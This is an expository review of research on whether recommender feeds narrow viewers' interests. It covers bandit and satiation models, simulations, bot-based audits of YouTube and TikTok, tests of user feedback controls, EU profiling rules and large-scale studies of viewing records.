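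The study compared five recommenders. Two were "oracles". One was always given the viewer's current interests and showed the top five items, and the other was told which interests would grow fastest and showed those items. The other three chose items by an upper confidence bound rule, by Thompson sampling and at random. Every recommender except the random one soon concentrated on five items. The oracles changed the viewer's interests fastest, and Thompson sampling changed them somewhat faster than the upper confidence bound rule. In this model, predicting the viewer's interests more accurately makes the narrowing worse.

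Jiang and colleagues tested exploration by adding random noise to the oracle that had access to current interests. A little noise sped up the drift, because it led to the showing of items whose appeal could grow faster than that of the original favourites. More noise slowed the drift again.

A growing catalogue helped only when the recommender used the new items. With slow growth, from 100 items to about 600 over 10,000 steps, random choice stopped the drift and the upper confidence bound rule almost did. Thompson sampling needed about 50,000 items by the end, which is as many new items as there were slots to fill. The drift continued under both oracles at every growth rate. On a video platform, the benefit also depends on what counts as an item. If the growing taste is for chess in general, the thousands of new chess videos that keep arriving do nothing to stop it.

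### If viewers get bored

Exposure can also have the opposite effect. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, modelled enjoyment that falls with repetition and recovers with rest. Without random variation, the enjoyment of a topic is

b − λs

where b is its appeal when fresh, s is the current level of satiation and λ is how much satiation hurts. At each step, the model adds 1 to s if the system has just shown the topic and then multiplies the result by γ, a number below 1.

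For example, suppose chess has a fresh appeal of 1.75 and astronomy has 1, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and the system has three slots to fill. A greedy system picks chess for the first two slots, and the topics then tie for the third.

| Slot | Greedy: chess, chess, astronomy | Planned: chess, astronomy, chess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Total enjoyment | 4.00 | 4.25 |

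The greedy system has exact information about how much the viewer would enjoy each video, so it needs to plan ahead rather than explore to improve its choices. However, if all topics have the same appeal and wear out and recover at the same speed, the greedy system rotates through them, and Liu and colleagues proved that this order is optimal. A system that treats tastes as fixed would calculate no benefit from rotating.

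Planning does not have to extend far ahead. In a test with five items and 30 steps, computing the best full sequence took 1,610 seconds, while planning up to 15 steps ahead took less than two seconds and produced similar total enjoyment.

In this model, boredom with one chess channel does not affect the appeal of another. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more general model in which one recommendation can change the appeal of many related items. If the influence of past recommendations fades steadily, as the researchers assume, repeating a well-chosen block of recommendations comes close to the best sequence that could be fixed in advance. Their method learns the viewer's reactions while it plans. Its shortfall grows with the square root of the number of recommendations, whereas an earlier method's grows with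 the two-thirds power. For a million recommendations, ignoring constants, those shortfalls are on the order of 1,000 and 10,000. But the assumption of fading influence rules out the runaway interests in Jiang and colleagues' model, and neither satiation model has been fitted to real viewers.

### When watching more means enjoying it less

In each of these models, the system can learn from a measure of success, such as completions or enjoyment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models viewers who sometimes keep watching against their own wishes. The platform's goal is to make viewers happy, but it can measure only how long they watch.

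In the model, a viewer gets an average value v from each video and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each video there is a probability q that the viewer would still benefit from more. There is also a probability p that the video triggers an impulse to watch the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness", after food that is hard to stop eating. A session therefore has a part that the viewer wants, followed by a part driven by impulse. The expected number of videos, T, and the expected net benefit, S, are

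T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the viewer stays away altogether. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, raising only p has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Videos per session | Net benefit to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (viewer quits) | 0 |

The platform sees engagement nearly triple before the viewer abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a platform can change only p, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the viewer with no net benefit. But longer sessions can also mean that the viewer benefits more. If p stays at 0 and better videos raise q from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions lengthen from five videos to ten and the net benefit doubles to 20. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these changes it has made.

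This matters for tests of variety because mixing two kinds of video averages their values of p. Suppose every video in a feed has p = 0.9, and the platform replaces half of them with otherwise identical videos that have p = 0.1. The average falls to 0.5, so sessions shrink from 14 videos to 6, but the net benefit rises from 1 to 9. An A/B test judged on watch time would reject the change. However, nothing in the model implies that unfamiliar topics are less moreish than familiar ones, so it does not predict that broader feeds will have this effect.

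Engagement is a good guide when few videos are hard to stop watching and all videos have about the same value. It can also mislead when no one is watching impulsively, for example if a long tutorial series replaces one short video that would have answered the question. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to tell these situations apart. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the videos are probably valuable but hard to stop watching.

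Return visits, which Meta's survey research treated as a better sign of value than clicks, can fail to reveal a fall in net benefit in this model. The viewer in the table comes back whether the net benefit is 10 or 1. In a real audience, people with better things to do would leave earlier, so a platform might see a gradual decline in return visits. The model also makes a value judgement by counting only the viewer's considered preferences as real. Kleinberg and colleagues did not test the model on viewing data.

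### Simulated audiences

Testing whether a whole audience ends up watching the same things requires a model of more than one viewer. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes an influential early simulation of this. The simulation had 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. Each user consumed one item per step, without repeats. Users knew almost exactly how much they would like each item, but they favoured items near the top of the list so strongly that the tenth item had to appeal about six times as much as the first for them to choose it.

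Chaney and colleagues measured the overlap between the items similar users consumed, and compared it with the overlap when a perfect recommender served the same users. When a system learned from user data only once, overlap rose slightly above this ideal and then returned to it. When the system retrained at every step on data that its own recommendations had influenced, overlap kept rising above the ideal without making users better off. This happened with four standard methods, including recommending popular items and matching items to users' past choices, but not with random recommendations. Users who got less value than they would have from the perfect recommender tended to be those whose choices overlapped most with other people's.

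The result concerns similarity between people and provides little evidence about whether any one person's range narrowed. Every user consumed a new item at each step under every recommender, so the number of different items per person could not fall.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) measured both individual and aggregate diversity in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. The paradox is the finding in some earlier studies that recommendations raise individual diversity but lower aggregate diversity. Barlacchi and colleagues started from records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then simulated two more years of choices. The Amazon catalogue had 1,448 items, apparently types of product such as coffee, and the Last.fm catalogue had 9,254 artists.

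Each simulated user made as many choices per day as the corresponding real person had. The user chose from the recommender's top 20 with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise from a set of 40% generally popular items, 40% personal favourites and 20% items new to that user. Barlacchi and colleagues tried adoption rates from 0 to 1 and eight recommenders, which they retrained every simulated month. They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 if nearly all of it goes to a few items.

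At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly over the artists they played. On Amazon, this effect was small and depended on the recommender. Aggregate diversity generally fell on Amazon as adoption rose. With the SpectralCF method, the Gini coefficient for the whole audience rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, and the average overlap between users more than doubled. On Last.fm, aggregate diversity changed little, and overlap rose by 15% at most.

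How much of the catalogue a recommender covers helps to explain the difference. Before the Amazon simulation began, SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the catalogue, about 25 items. The other two methods that concentrated demand the most covered 4% and 7%, while the remaining five covered between 39% and 71%. The most accurate of the eight also had the widest coverage, so a system can recommend a broad range without giving up accuracy.

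Barlacchi and colleagues then examined the gain in individual diversity by following each group over time. Users with higher adoption rates began with more evenly spread consumption, but consumption became less even over the months at every adoption rate. They conclude that the paradox is largely an artefact of comparing groups only at the end, and that the feedback loop steadily reduces individual diversity.

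The simulation does not establish that recommendations cause this decline, because consumption became less even at every adoption rate tested, including zero. At zero, users never take a recommendation, but they still often choose personal favourites and popular items, which is enough to concentrate their consumption.

The Gini coefficient covers only items that a person has consumed, so trying something new can make that person look less diverse. For someone who has played two artists ten times each, playing a third artist once raises the coefficient from 0 to 0.29. Some of the decline in diversity over two years could therefore come from people sampling new things once or twice while continuing to replay old favourites. The evidence on aggregate diversity is firmer because it compares the same audience with and without recommendations, but the results vary greatly between recommenders and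 between shopping and music.

### Can there be too much exploration?

Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, looked for the point where more exploration stops helping a user. They used about a million film ratings from the research site MovieLens and 19 million plays from Last.fm. They ran four ordinary recommenders without varying exploration directly, measured how evenly each recommended list was spread over groups of similar items, and sorted the lists from least to most varied. They scored each list mainly by whether it contained the next item the user actually chose.

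Ayiku and colleagues found that on Last.fm, one standard method scored steadily worse as its lists became more varied, while a neural network improved at first and then levelled off. On MovieLens, variety made little difference for most methods. People with short histories usually reached "saturation" earlier, and the researchers argue that systems should adapt the amount of exploration to each person.

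The study offers weak support for that advice, though the advice may be good. Nobody saw the lists, so, as in other offline tests, unfamiliar items count as misses even if a person would have loved them. The more varied lists may also have been made for people whose tastes were harder to predict, which would lower the score too.

Noise is a further problem for the finding about short histories. Ayiku and colleagues define a person's saturation point as the first increase in variety that fails to raise the score, so a flat result counts as saturation. If the scores were pure noise, the first increase in variety would fail to raise the score about half the time, and at least one of the first two increases would fail five times in six. Scores based on short histories are noisier, so even people who benefit from variety could appear to saturate early. Measuring how much unfamiliar material people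 tolerate requires experiments that show it to them.

### Which results depend on which assumptions

The models can be compared by what happens to each result when one of its assumptions changes.

| Result | Must exposure change taste? | Must viewers accept what they are shown? | Must the catalogue be fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice gets stuck on topic A | No | Yes; searching for B can free it | No, if the system judges whole topics |
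| Interests drift without limit (Jiang and colleagues) | Yes | Partly; liking grows through clicks | No, unless the system explores new items |
| Rotating topics raises enjoyment (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, through boredom | Yes | Not tested |
| Longer sessions leave viewers worse off (Kleinberg and colleagues) | No | Yes, on impulse | No |
| Similar users become too similar (Chaney and colleagues) | No | Largely; they favour the top of the list | No |
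| Demand concentrates on Amazon (Barlacchi and colleagues) | No, but past choices shape later ones | Yes; it generally grows with adoption | Not tested |

A feed can therefore narrow without changing anyone's tastes, and the lock-in example shows that it can over-exploit as it narrows. Even in Jiang and colleagues' model, a user's interest in an item changes only when the system shows it. A topic that disappears from the feed keeps its appeal, so a system that starts exploring late can still find it.

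The assumption about acceptance matters more. In the lock-in example, a viewer who searches for topic B once in every 20 videos gives the system the same evidence it would get by exploring with 5% of its slots. So how much a platform needs to explore depends partly on how much its viewers search, follow links from friends or use other apps. Viewers have less opportunity to do this in a feed that plays one video after another than on a homepage with a search box, and none of these models was calibrated on either kind of interface.

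A growing catalogue may not prevent users from becoming too similar. In a simulation, Chaney and colleagues added ten items for every one that a user consumed, and users still became too similar.

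## Audits of YouTube and TikTok with test accounts and donated histories

Outside researchers audit YouTube and TikTok to find out what the platforms do in practice, not just in simulations. They record what the platforms show to accounts whose behaviour is known. Auditors can't read the code or assign users to two versions of the ranking system, so what they can learn depends heavily on whose behaviour they study.

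### Scripted accounts and donated records

Some auditors create accounts and run them with scripts that, for example, watch every cooking video to the end and skip everything else. Researchers call these accounts sock puppets or bots. If two groups of bots differ only in how long they watch, a consistent difference between their feeds shows the effect of watch time. But bots don't enjoy videos, so auditors can't use them to learn whether a feed serves its viewer well.

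Other auditors ask real viewers for their records. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people can get a copy of the data a platform holds about them. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) used this right to study TikTok histories, partly because what people report about their online activity can be unreliable. Donated histories don't come from a controlled experiment, so a history full of chess videos could reflect the recommender pushing chess or the viewer's own love of it.

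Donors also select themselves. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 survey participants to donate their TikTok data. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of them never donated, so at most 14% of those invited did.

### Watching for 3, 15 or 60 seconds on YouTube Shorts

Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, tested how watch time alone affects Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. They collected 1,000 starting videos on each of four subjects: two broad (Russia's and China's roles in the world) and two narrower (the Russia–Ukraine war and the South China Sea dispute).

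A scripted browser scrolled through 50 recommendations from every starting video under each of two rules. Under the baseline rule, it watched each video for 3 seconds. Under the interest rule, it watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant the title was to the subject. The two rules together produced 400,000 recommendations.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each video's relevance from its title alone (0 for irrelevant, 1 for somewhat relevant, 2 for highly relevant). These scores determined how long the browser watched and were also the outcome measure. When the researchers rated 100 titles by hand, their ratings matched the model's for over 85%. For each path, they calculated the area under the relevance curve, which is roughly the sum of its 50 scores and could reach about 100. They compared the two rules with paired t-tests.

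| Subject | Always 3 seconds | Interest-based | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, broad | 8.10 | 15.92 | 97% | under 0.001 |
| China, broad | 5.14 | 12.88 | 151% | under 0.001 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 6.82 | 8.45 | 24% | 0.001 |
| South China Sea | 5.06 | 5.75 | 14% | 0.028 |

Watching longer clearly brought more videos on the two broad subjects, and the difference appeared early in the path and lasted to the end. The effect was much weaker for the narrower subjects. The South China Sea result would not survive a common correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125.

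At 3 seconds, the South China Sea paths had almost as much relevant material as the paths about China, so the narrow subjects did not simply give the browser fewer chances to show interest. YouTube may have had fewer Shorts about the dispute to recommend. It may also have treated watching one of them for a long time as interest in China, ships or military news generally.

Dagtas and colleagues describe the overall result as a rapid narrowing of content diversity, but they measured relevance, not diversity. Even the highest total, 15.92, averages only about 0.32 per video. Since a relevant title scores 1 or 2, only between 16% and 32% of those recommendations were related to Russia.

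Several confounders also remain. Trending videos, the time of day and regional popularity could all have affected the paths, and pairing paths by starting video removes these influences only if both runs faced the same conditions. The audit used a logged-out browser and cleared its cookies each time, so it covers only how recommendations react within one session to a viewer with no watch history. A similar binge might change the feed less for someone with years of watch history.

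### How fast TikTok builds a feed around one interest

TikTok's main feed, For You, depends almost entirely on recommendations. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used bots programmed to show an interest in gaming, food or both. Each bot watched about 500 videos a day for roughly a week in the summer of 2024. The bots liked videos that matched their assigned interests, rewatched them up to three times and followed the creators. They watched only 5 to 10% of any other video.

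The share of matching videos usually jumped within the first 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. On average, the jump came after 66 videos for the gaming bots and 140 for the food bots. Over the whole run, 67% of the gaming bots' videos were about gaming and 52% of the food bots' videos were about food. In five of the gaming runs, food made up only 2 to 4% of the feed, so the food bots' behaviour had greatly changed what they were shown.

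Once a feed had adapted, the video just shown had little bearing on the next one. A gaming bot's chance of getting a gaming video was 68% after another gaming video and 67% after something else. For food, the figures were 56% and 50%. This looks more like a fairly steady mixture than a response to the last video watched. Bots with both interests got an uneven mixture of about 49% gaming, 18% food and 33% other material, even though they followed the same rules for both subjects.

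The share of hashtags that a bot had not seen before fell over the week. Some of this decline is expected, because any growing list of hashtags accumulates repeats. Comparisons between bots are more informative. Bots that received more matching videos saw a smaller proportion of distinct hashtags, with correlations from −0.71 to −0.92. Matching videos also tended to have fewer likes than other videos, so as the feed narrowed in subject, it moved away from the most popular videos and in that sense became more novel.

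Audits like this one can become outdated quickly. An earlier audit by Boeker and Urman found that following a creator influenced TikTok's feed most. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes a rerun three years later, in which watching had the strongest effect, especially when a bot watched for longer or more than once. But TikTok's own data on the bots suggested that the recommender may have ignored their likes and follows in some tests, and following did not seem to work on the website even for ordinary accounts. The difference in results may therefore be partly due to how TikTok handles bots.

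### What real TikTok histories contain

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues tried to separate exploitation from exploration in the histories of real viewers. Of their 347 data donors, 220 had at least 1,000 recommendations, and they analysed the first 1,000 for each of these.

They labelled a video as exploitation if it met any of seven conditions linking it to the viewer's past. For instance, it might share a hashtag or creator with one of the previous 50 videos that the viewer had liked or watched to the end. Two of the conditions covered the viewer's whole history, using videos saved as favourites and creators the viewer followed. They counted all other videos as exploration.

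By this method, slightly more than half of the videos were exploitation. Some matches occur by chance, however, because popular hashtags turn up everywhere. To estimate how many, Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled videos between viewers, and about 20% still met a condition. They concluded that TikTok exploited known interests in 30 to 50% of recommendations. A rough correction gives a figure within that range. If p is the true share of exploitation and 20% of the remaining videos match by accident, then

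0.50 = p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

and p is about 0.38.

The remaining videos were labeled exploration because the seven conditions didn't explain them, but they weren't necessarily deliberate tests. They could include popular videos and confident predictions based on similar viewers, such as YouTube's example of recommending jazz to tennis fans.

The share of exploitation rose at first, partly because the first videos had fewer than 50 before them to match. It then stayed roughly level from about the 100th video to the 1,000th. So these feeds did not become steadily more personalised, at least over the viewing time covered, which may have been less than ten hours.

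To see which signals mattered, Vombatkere and colleagues compared viewers with the most and least exploitation in their feeds.

| | Least exploitation | Most exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Videos labelled exploitation | 31% | 74% |
| Videos liked | 3% | 14% |
| Videos from followed creators | 2% | 30% |
| Average share of a video watched | 84% | 93% |
| Videos skipped within a second | 9% | 11% |

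They concluded that likes and follows influence personalisation most, that watch time matters less, and that quick skips make no clear difference. However, the definition of exploitation itself uses likes and follows. When someone likes many videos, later videos have more chances to meet that definition, even if TikTok ignores likes. The comparison therefore can't settle the disagreement with the 2025 rerun, which found that watching was the strongest signal.

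*Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), another study of real TikTok users, found that people spent much of each day's viewing on a few topics, but these topics changed frequently. It also found that recommendations did not reflect the actions a user had just taken. This fits the steady mixture that Baumann and colleagues saw after their bots' feeds had adapted, and contradicts a common belief that every swipe immediately reshapes the feed.

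### Why scripted accounts may overstate narrowing

A bot that watches only gaming videos gives a recommender an extremely clear signal, because it never gets bored, clicks on a friend's link or leaves a video playing unattended. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their bots liked, rewatched and followed more consistently than any person would. If a real viewer behaved this way, the best feed might contain only gaming videos, and a feed that never went beyond two-thirds gaming would seem to fall short.

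Bots also usually start with new accounts, so the system has only one interest to base recommendations on. When a person with several established interests spends an evening on gaming, the system can still recommend videos about the others. The changing daily interests reported in *Counting How the Seconds Count* suggest that real viewers keep showing the system a variety of interests.

Vombatkere and colleagues ran five bots that watched, skipped, liked and followed with fixed probabilities, whatever the subject of the video. Only 31% of the videos they were shown counted as exploitation, compared with just over half for real viewers. Tests with random bots like these probably understate how much an ordinary person's feed narrows, while tests with bots that stick to one subject probably overstate it. If TikTok ignores some of the bots' likes and follows, that would also make their feeds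 less personalised than people's.

Auditors have tried to make their test accounts more lifelike. The bots in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) watched for about an hour a day over 15 days, close to an average user's daily time in the app. *PersonaAct* (2026) proposes AI agents modelled on individual short-video users, on the grounds that ordinary sock puppets don't behave realistically. Another approach is to have bots replay a real person's watch history.

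### Bots that copy a person and then let go

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues examined whether YouTube's recommendations lead people towards more partisan videos than they would otherwise choose. They used real histories from the research company Nielsen, which had recorded the desktop browsing of a panel of 87,988 Americans.

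For each of 125 viewers, four bots watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched. One bot then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The other three, called "counterfactual bots", followed only recommendations: one always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. Because all four bots had the same watch history up to that point, the researchers could compare the person's real path with what would have happened if the person had followed only YouTube's recommendations.

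The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the people they had copied. The gap was small for people who mostly watched mainstream news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. Some people had watched a burst of far-right videos just before these bots switched from copying them to following recommendations. Those people went on to watch more far-right videos than the bots did, so the burst seems to reflect a change in what they wanted more than an overreaction by YouTube.

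Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mainly determine what they watch. To measure preference, they subtract the partisanship of a bot's path from that of the person's path. But YouTube may have influenced the person's path too, since the person may have clicked on recommendations along the way, and earlier recommendations may have shaped their tastes. The experiment shows that these viewers chose videos more partisan than the ones YouTube would have chosen for them, but not what they would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

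A feed can also become less partisan without covering a wider variety of subjects, for example by replacing far-right commentary with mainstream coverage of the same stories.

A second experiment tested the effect of recent history more directly. Bots copied a viewer of far-right videos for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to the history of someone who watched mainstream videos. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos after the switch, and the longer far-right history did not slow this down. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations remained after 90, and they faded more slowly for bots with the longer far-right history.

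This difference fits the homepage's heavier reliance on watch history. Quickly dropping old subjects from the recommendations helps someone who wants to leave a subject behind. But a viewer who spends a few evenings on something new may also stop seeing recommendations for an interest they still have, and having watched 120 videos about that interest would not keep it in the sidebar.

The count of 30 videos can't be converted into days of normal viewing because the researchers, to make the experiments feasible, compressed months of viewing into two or three days, halved the watch times and capped them at ten minutes. They also used only desktop histories and tested only political interests, so recommendations related to a hobby might fade at a different rate on a phone.

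### Telling the system to stop

Viewers can try to correct a feed that relies too much on something they have watched. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's controls for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Their 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each of them to a group. In all but one group, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube a "dislike", a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from watch history or, in a control group, nothing.

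According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 6,147 people rejected 30,314 videos, or about five each. Research assistants then judged 44,434 pairs of a rejected video and a later recommendation, and called the recommendation bad if the two were too similar.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested the same controls with bots. Each bot watched 40 videos about one of four political or anti-religious topics, then tried 40 times to remove the topic using a single method. The topic filled 2–11% of the top homepage recommendations at the start and 20–37% after the 40 videos. The table gives Mozilla's bad recommendation rates as Tubefilter (2022) reported them, the share of bad recommendations that Mozilla says each control prevented, and the bots' results.

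| Control | Bad recommendations (Mozilla) | Prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in topic on homepage (Liu, Wu and Resnick) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – | None; it rose by 32% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from history | 28% | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% | 88% |

Mozilla's rates are much higher than a typical viewer would experience, because the research assistants mostly judged pairs chosen to cover a wide range of predicted similarity. Across all pairs, Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates a rate of about 2.3% in the control group. The comparison between groups is still useful because participants were randomly assigned.

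The studies disagree most about "not interested", which was the least effective control in Mozilla's test and the most effective in the test with bots. This is probably largely because people and bots used it differently. The bots kept rejecting a single topic and watched nothing else during the clean-up. Mozilla's volunteers rejected about five videos each, on any subject, and could keep watching similar ones. The two studies also counted different things. Mozilla looked for similar videos anywhere on YouTube, whereas the bots' large improvements appeared only on the homepage. Liu, Wu and Resnick found that no control significantly affected the recommendations beside a video, and Mozilla also found weaker effects there.

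In reply to Mozilla's study, a YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that these controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints because doing so could create echo chambers. Many viewers don't know the controls exist. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu, Wu and Resnick, adjusted to match YouTube's adult audience, 44% had not known about "not interested" and about 65% had not known about "don't recommend channel". Making feedback easier may help, since people who saw Mozilla's one-click button gave feedback about twice as often as those who didn't.

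In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, the most recent test, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) developed a way to copy one TikTok account's viewing history to others in the mobile app, so that several bots could start from the same history and then behave differently. After bots had shown an interest in cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for those that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped everything, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was about the same as for an account with no history of interest in cooking.

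The team then ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten of the 15 runs, with no clear difference in the other five. Some of the bots then went back to watching the topic. Among bots that had only skipped, the topic returned significantly in 11 of 15 runs. It returned less often after "Not Interested", in two of five runs each for cooking and fitness.

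Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse and present it as a limit on users' control. A feed that starts offering betting videos again after a moment of weakness could harm someone trying to stop gambling. But a person who has regained an interest in cooking would want the feed to respond, and the bots' behaviour is the same in both cases. The experiment didn't cover TikTok's options to filter out keywords and refresh the feed. "Not Interested" is also easy to miss, since users have to press and hold a video or open the share menu to find it.

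### Turning off profiling

In the EU, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling, as DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* explains. Profiling here means the automated analysis of personal data, including what someone has watched. In 2025 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board added that platforms should present the options equally and not nudge users towards the one that uses profiling.

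European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group based in Brussels, argues that YouTube breaks these rules. Its *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), sent to the Belgian regulator in March, says that the only way to get YouTube's unprofiled version is to turn off watch history. In February 2026 this took five steps on the website and seven in the Android app, and none of the screens mentioned the unprofiled version. The homepage then went blank except for a prompt to turn history back on, which took two clicks. Recommendations still appeared beside videos. In a similar case in 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled against the design of Facebook and Instagram.

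YouTube's homepage is blank without watch history, so researchers have little chance to test whether a feed that doesn't use this history would serve viewers better than a profiled one. EDRi suggests filling the page with the videos that other users watch most. That could introduce people to subjects outside their usual viewing, but it would also show everyone much the same popular videos, which would tend to reduce aggregate diversity.

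## Viewing records and satisfaction surveys

Test accounts usually run for days or weeks, whereas viewing records cover real people for months or years. Researchers can therefore see whether the range of subjects people watch shrinks over time, and whether people who watch a wider range keep coming back. Surveys add people's own opinions of what they saw. But very few of these studies assigned people at random to a broader or narrower feed, so most of their findings have more than one possible explanation.

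### Narrowing with and without recommendations

In 2011 the writer Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" for the idea that personalisation gradually keeps each user from seeing most of what exists. Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in *Exploring the filter bubble* on MovieLens, where people rate films and receive recommendations. They had 17 years of data, according to Communications of the ACM.

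The researchers used descriptive tags to compare the films' content. As Nguyen explained in a summary, they dropped each person's first 15 ratings because MovieLens had picked those films to learn about new users. They also dropped ratings from the following three months, when people might still be rating films they had seen before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. "Followers" took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and "ignorers" never took any. The researchers compared how varied the films were at the beginning and end of each group's history.

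Both groups' films became more alike, but the followers' films less so. The researchers found that the recommendations also became "slightly" more alike over time. Followers also gave their films higher ratings.

The ignorers' range shrank although they took no recommendations, which suggests that tastes settle to some extent without an algorithm. Nguyen's explanation was that people don't like to risk their time on an unfamiliar film. The followers' wider range is harder to attribute to the recommender, because people chose whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may have been more curious from the start. The study also covers ratings, and someone who joins a film site may first rate famous films of every kind and later add only what they have just watched.

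### New users of Chinese short-video apps

Researchers in China often use the term "information cocoon" for a state in which someone consumes very similar material, whatever the cause. Li, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform*, followed 569,975 people who joined Kuaishou on 1 January 2021. Kuaishou sorts its videos into categories at three levels, so a panda video belongs to animals, then wild animals, then pandas. Li and colleagues counted how many of the finest categories each person watched in a week. They also calculated the entropy of the person's viewing across broad categories:

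H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of watched videos in category i. With natural logarithms, someone who divides their viewing equally among four categories scores 1.39, while someone who gives 70% to one category and 10% to each of the other three scores 0.94.

Variety rose for about two months and then fell, except that entropy stayed level among the most active users. Li and colleagues grouped people by how many weeks they used the app, so the fall isn't simply the result of some users leaving. But people may have watched fewer videos per week as the year went on, and someone who watches 50 videos usually covers fewer categories than someone who watches 200. Entropy depends less on the amount of viewing, and the fact that it stayed level among the most active users is evidence against a general narrowing.

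People also watched a narrower range of videos than Kuaishou showed them. The videos someone watches are a subset of those they see, so they cannot cover more categories, but their entropy could have been higher or lower.

Li and colleagues then looked for causes. As a measure of how well Kuaishou predicted each person's tastes, they used the share of recommended videos that the person watched at least halfway. This share had almost no relationship with the variety of what people watched (a correlation of −0.05). People who followed a wider range of creators watched a somewhat wider range of videos (0.17). But when the researchers counted only creators that people had followed outside the recommended feeds, for example after a search or a friend's link, the correlation was close to zero (0.004).

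That last result is relevant to over-exploiting because people with broad interests should have watched more broadly in the feed too if it had picked up the interests they pursued elsewhere on Kuaishou. Li and colleagues conclude that the recommender does not fully capture people's demand for variety. Other possible explanations are that people follow too few creators outside the feed to reveal their interests, or that they prefer to pursue some interests through search.

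*Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble* (Sukiennik, Gao and Li, 2024) examined a year of records from 400,000 new users of a leading Chinese short-video app. Late in the year, users watched fewer of the 58 broad categories per week. Their viewing did not narrow in this way across mid-level categories, and it changed little across the finest ones. For example, a viewer might lose interest in films and music but watch more genres of computer games, and so watch fewer broad categories but more mid-level ones. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Kuaishou study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

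Sukiennik and colleagues' figures for how many people were in a bubble are less useful. They counted anyone who watched fewer categories than the median user that week as being in the bubble, so the share can never exceed half, even if everyone's viewing narrows. For example, if three viewers go from watching 10, 20 and 30 categories to 5, 10 and 15, one in three is in the bubble both before and after.

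*A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform* (2025) applies a similar rule to seven days of viewing. The share in the bubble held steady among people who watched at least three videos a day and rose among those who watched fewer. Someone who watches two videos a day can cover at most two fine categories that day, so this measure partly reflects how much people watch.

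*Understanding the Dynamics of Information Cocoons on Social Media Platforms* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct estimate. It defines a cocoon as a loss of entropy and reports that 55.7% of 118,386 new social media users fell into one within a year. The users' own choices contributed more than the algorithm did. The percentage depends heavily on how large a loss counts as a cocoon. If any drop in entropy between two dates were enough, random variation alone would put about half of all users in one.

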